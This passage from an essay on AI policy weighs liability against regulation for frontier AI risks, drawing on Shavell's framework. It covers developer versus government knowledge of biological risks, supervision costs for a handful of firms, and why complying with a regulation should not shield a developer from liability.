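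People disagree most about whether developers or governments understand the risks better. Developers know their own models better, which favours liability, but Shavell made an exception for risks that take special effort or expertise to understand, because a company may have too little reason to pay for research that benefits everyone. The danger from a biological model depends partly on classified knowledge about weapons and on how many people want to use them, and governments know more about both. For some dangers, neither side knows much. Requiring tests can then produce the missing information, while regulators who prescribe a particular safeguard may well choose the wrong one.

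Liability is normally cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only after someone gets hurt, while a regulator has to supervise careful and careless companies alike. The advantage shrinks when there are few companies to supervise. Belfield expected international rules on frontier AI to concentrate on 5 to 10 of the biggest companies, and supervising that many would cost very little compared with a pandemic. The cost would matter more if the threshold covered several hundred developers, as David Sacks fears a low compute threshold eventually would.

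Shavell favoured using both regulation and liability, because regulators make mistakes about which precautions are worthwhile, and companies can't always pay damages or don't always get sued. He also argued that obeying a regulation shouldn't automatically protect a company from liability, because the company would then have no reason to do more than the regulation required. Under his approach, a developer could still be sued if its model passed every official test but its own engineers had found a danger the tests missed.
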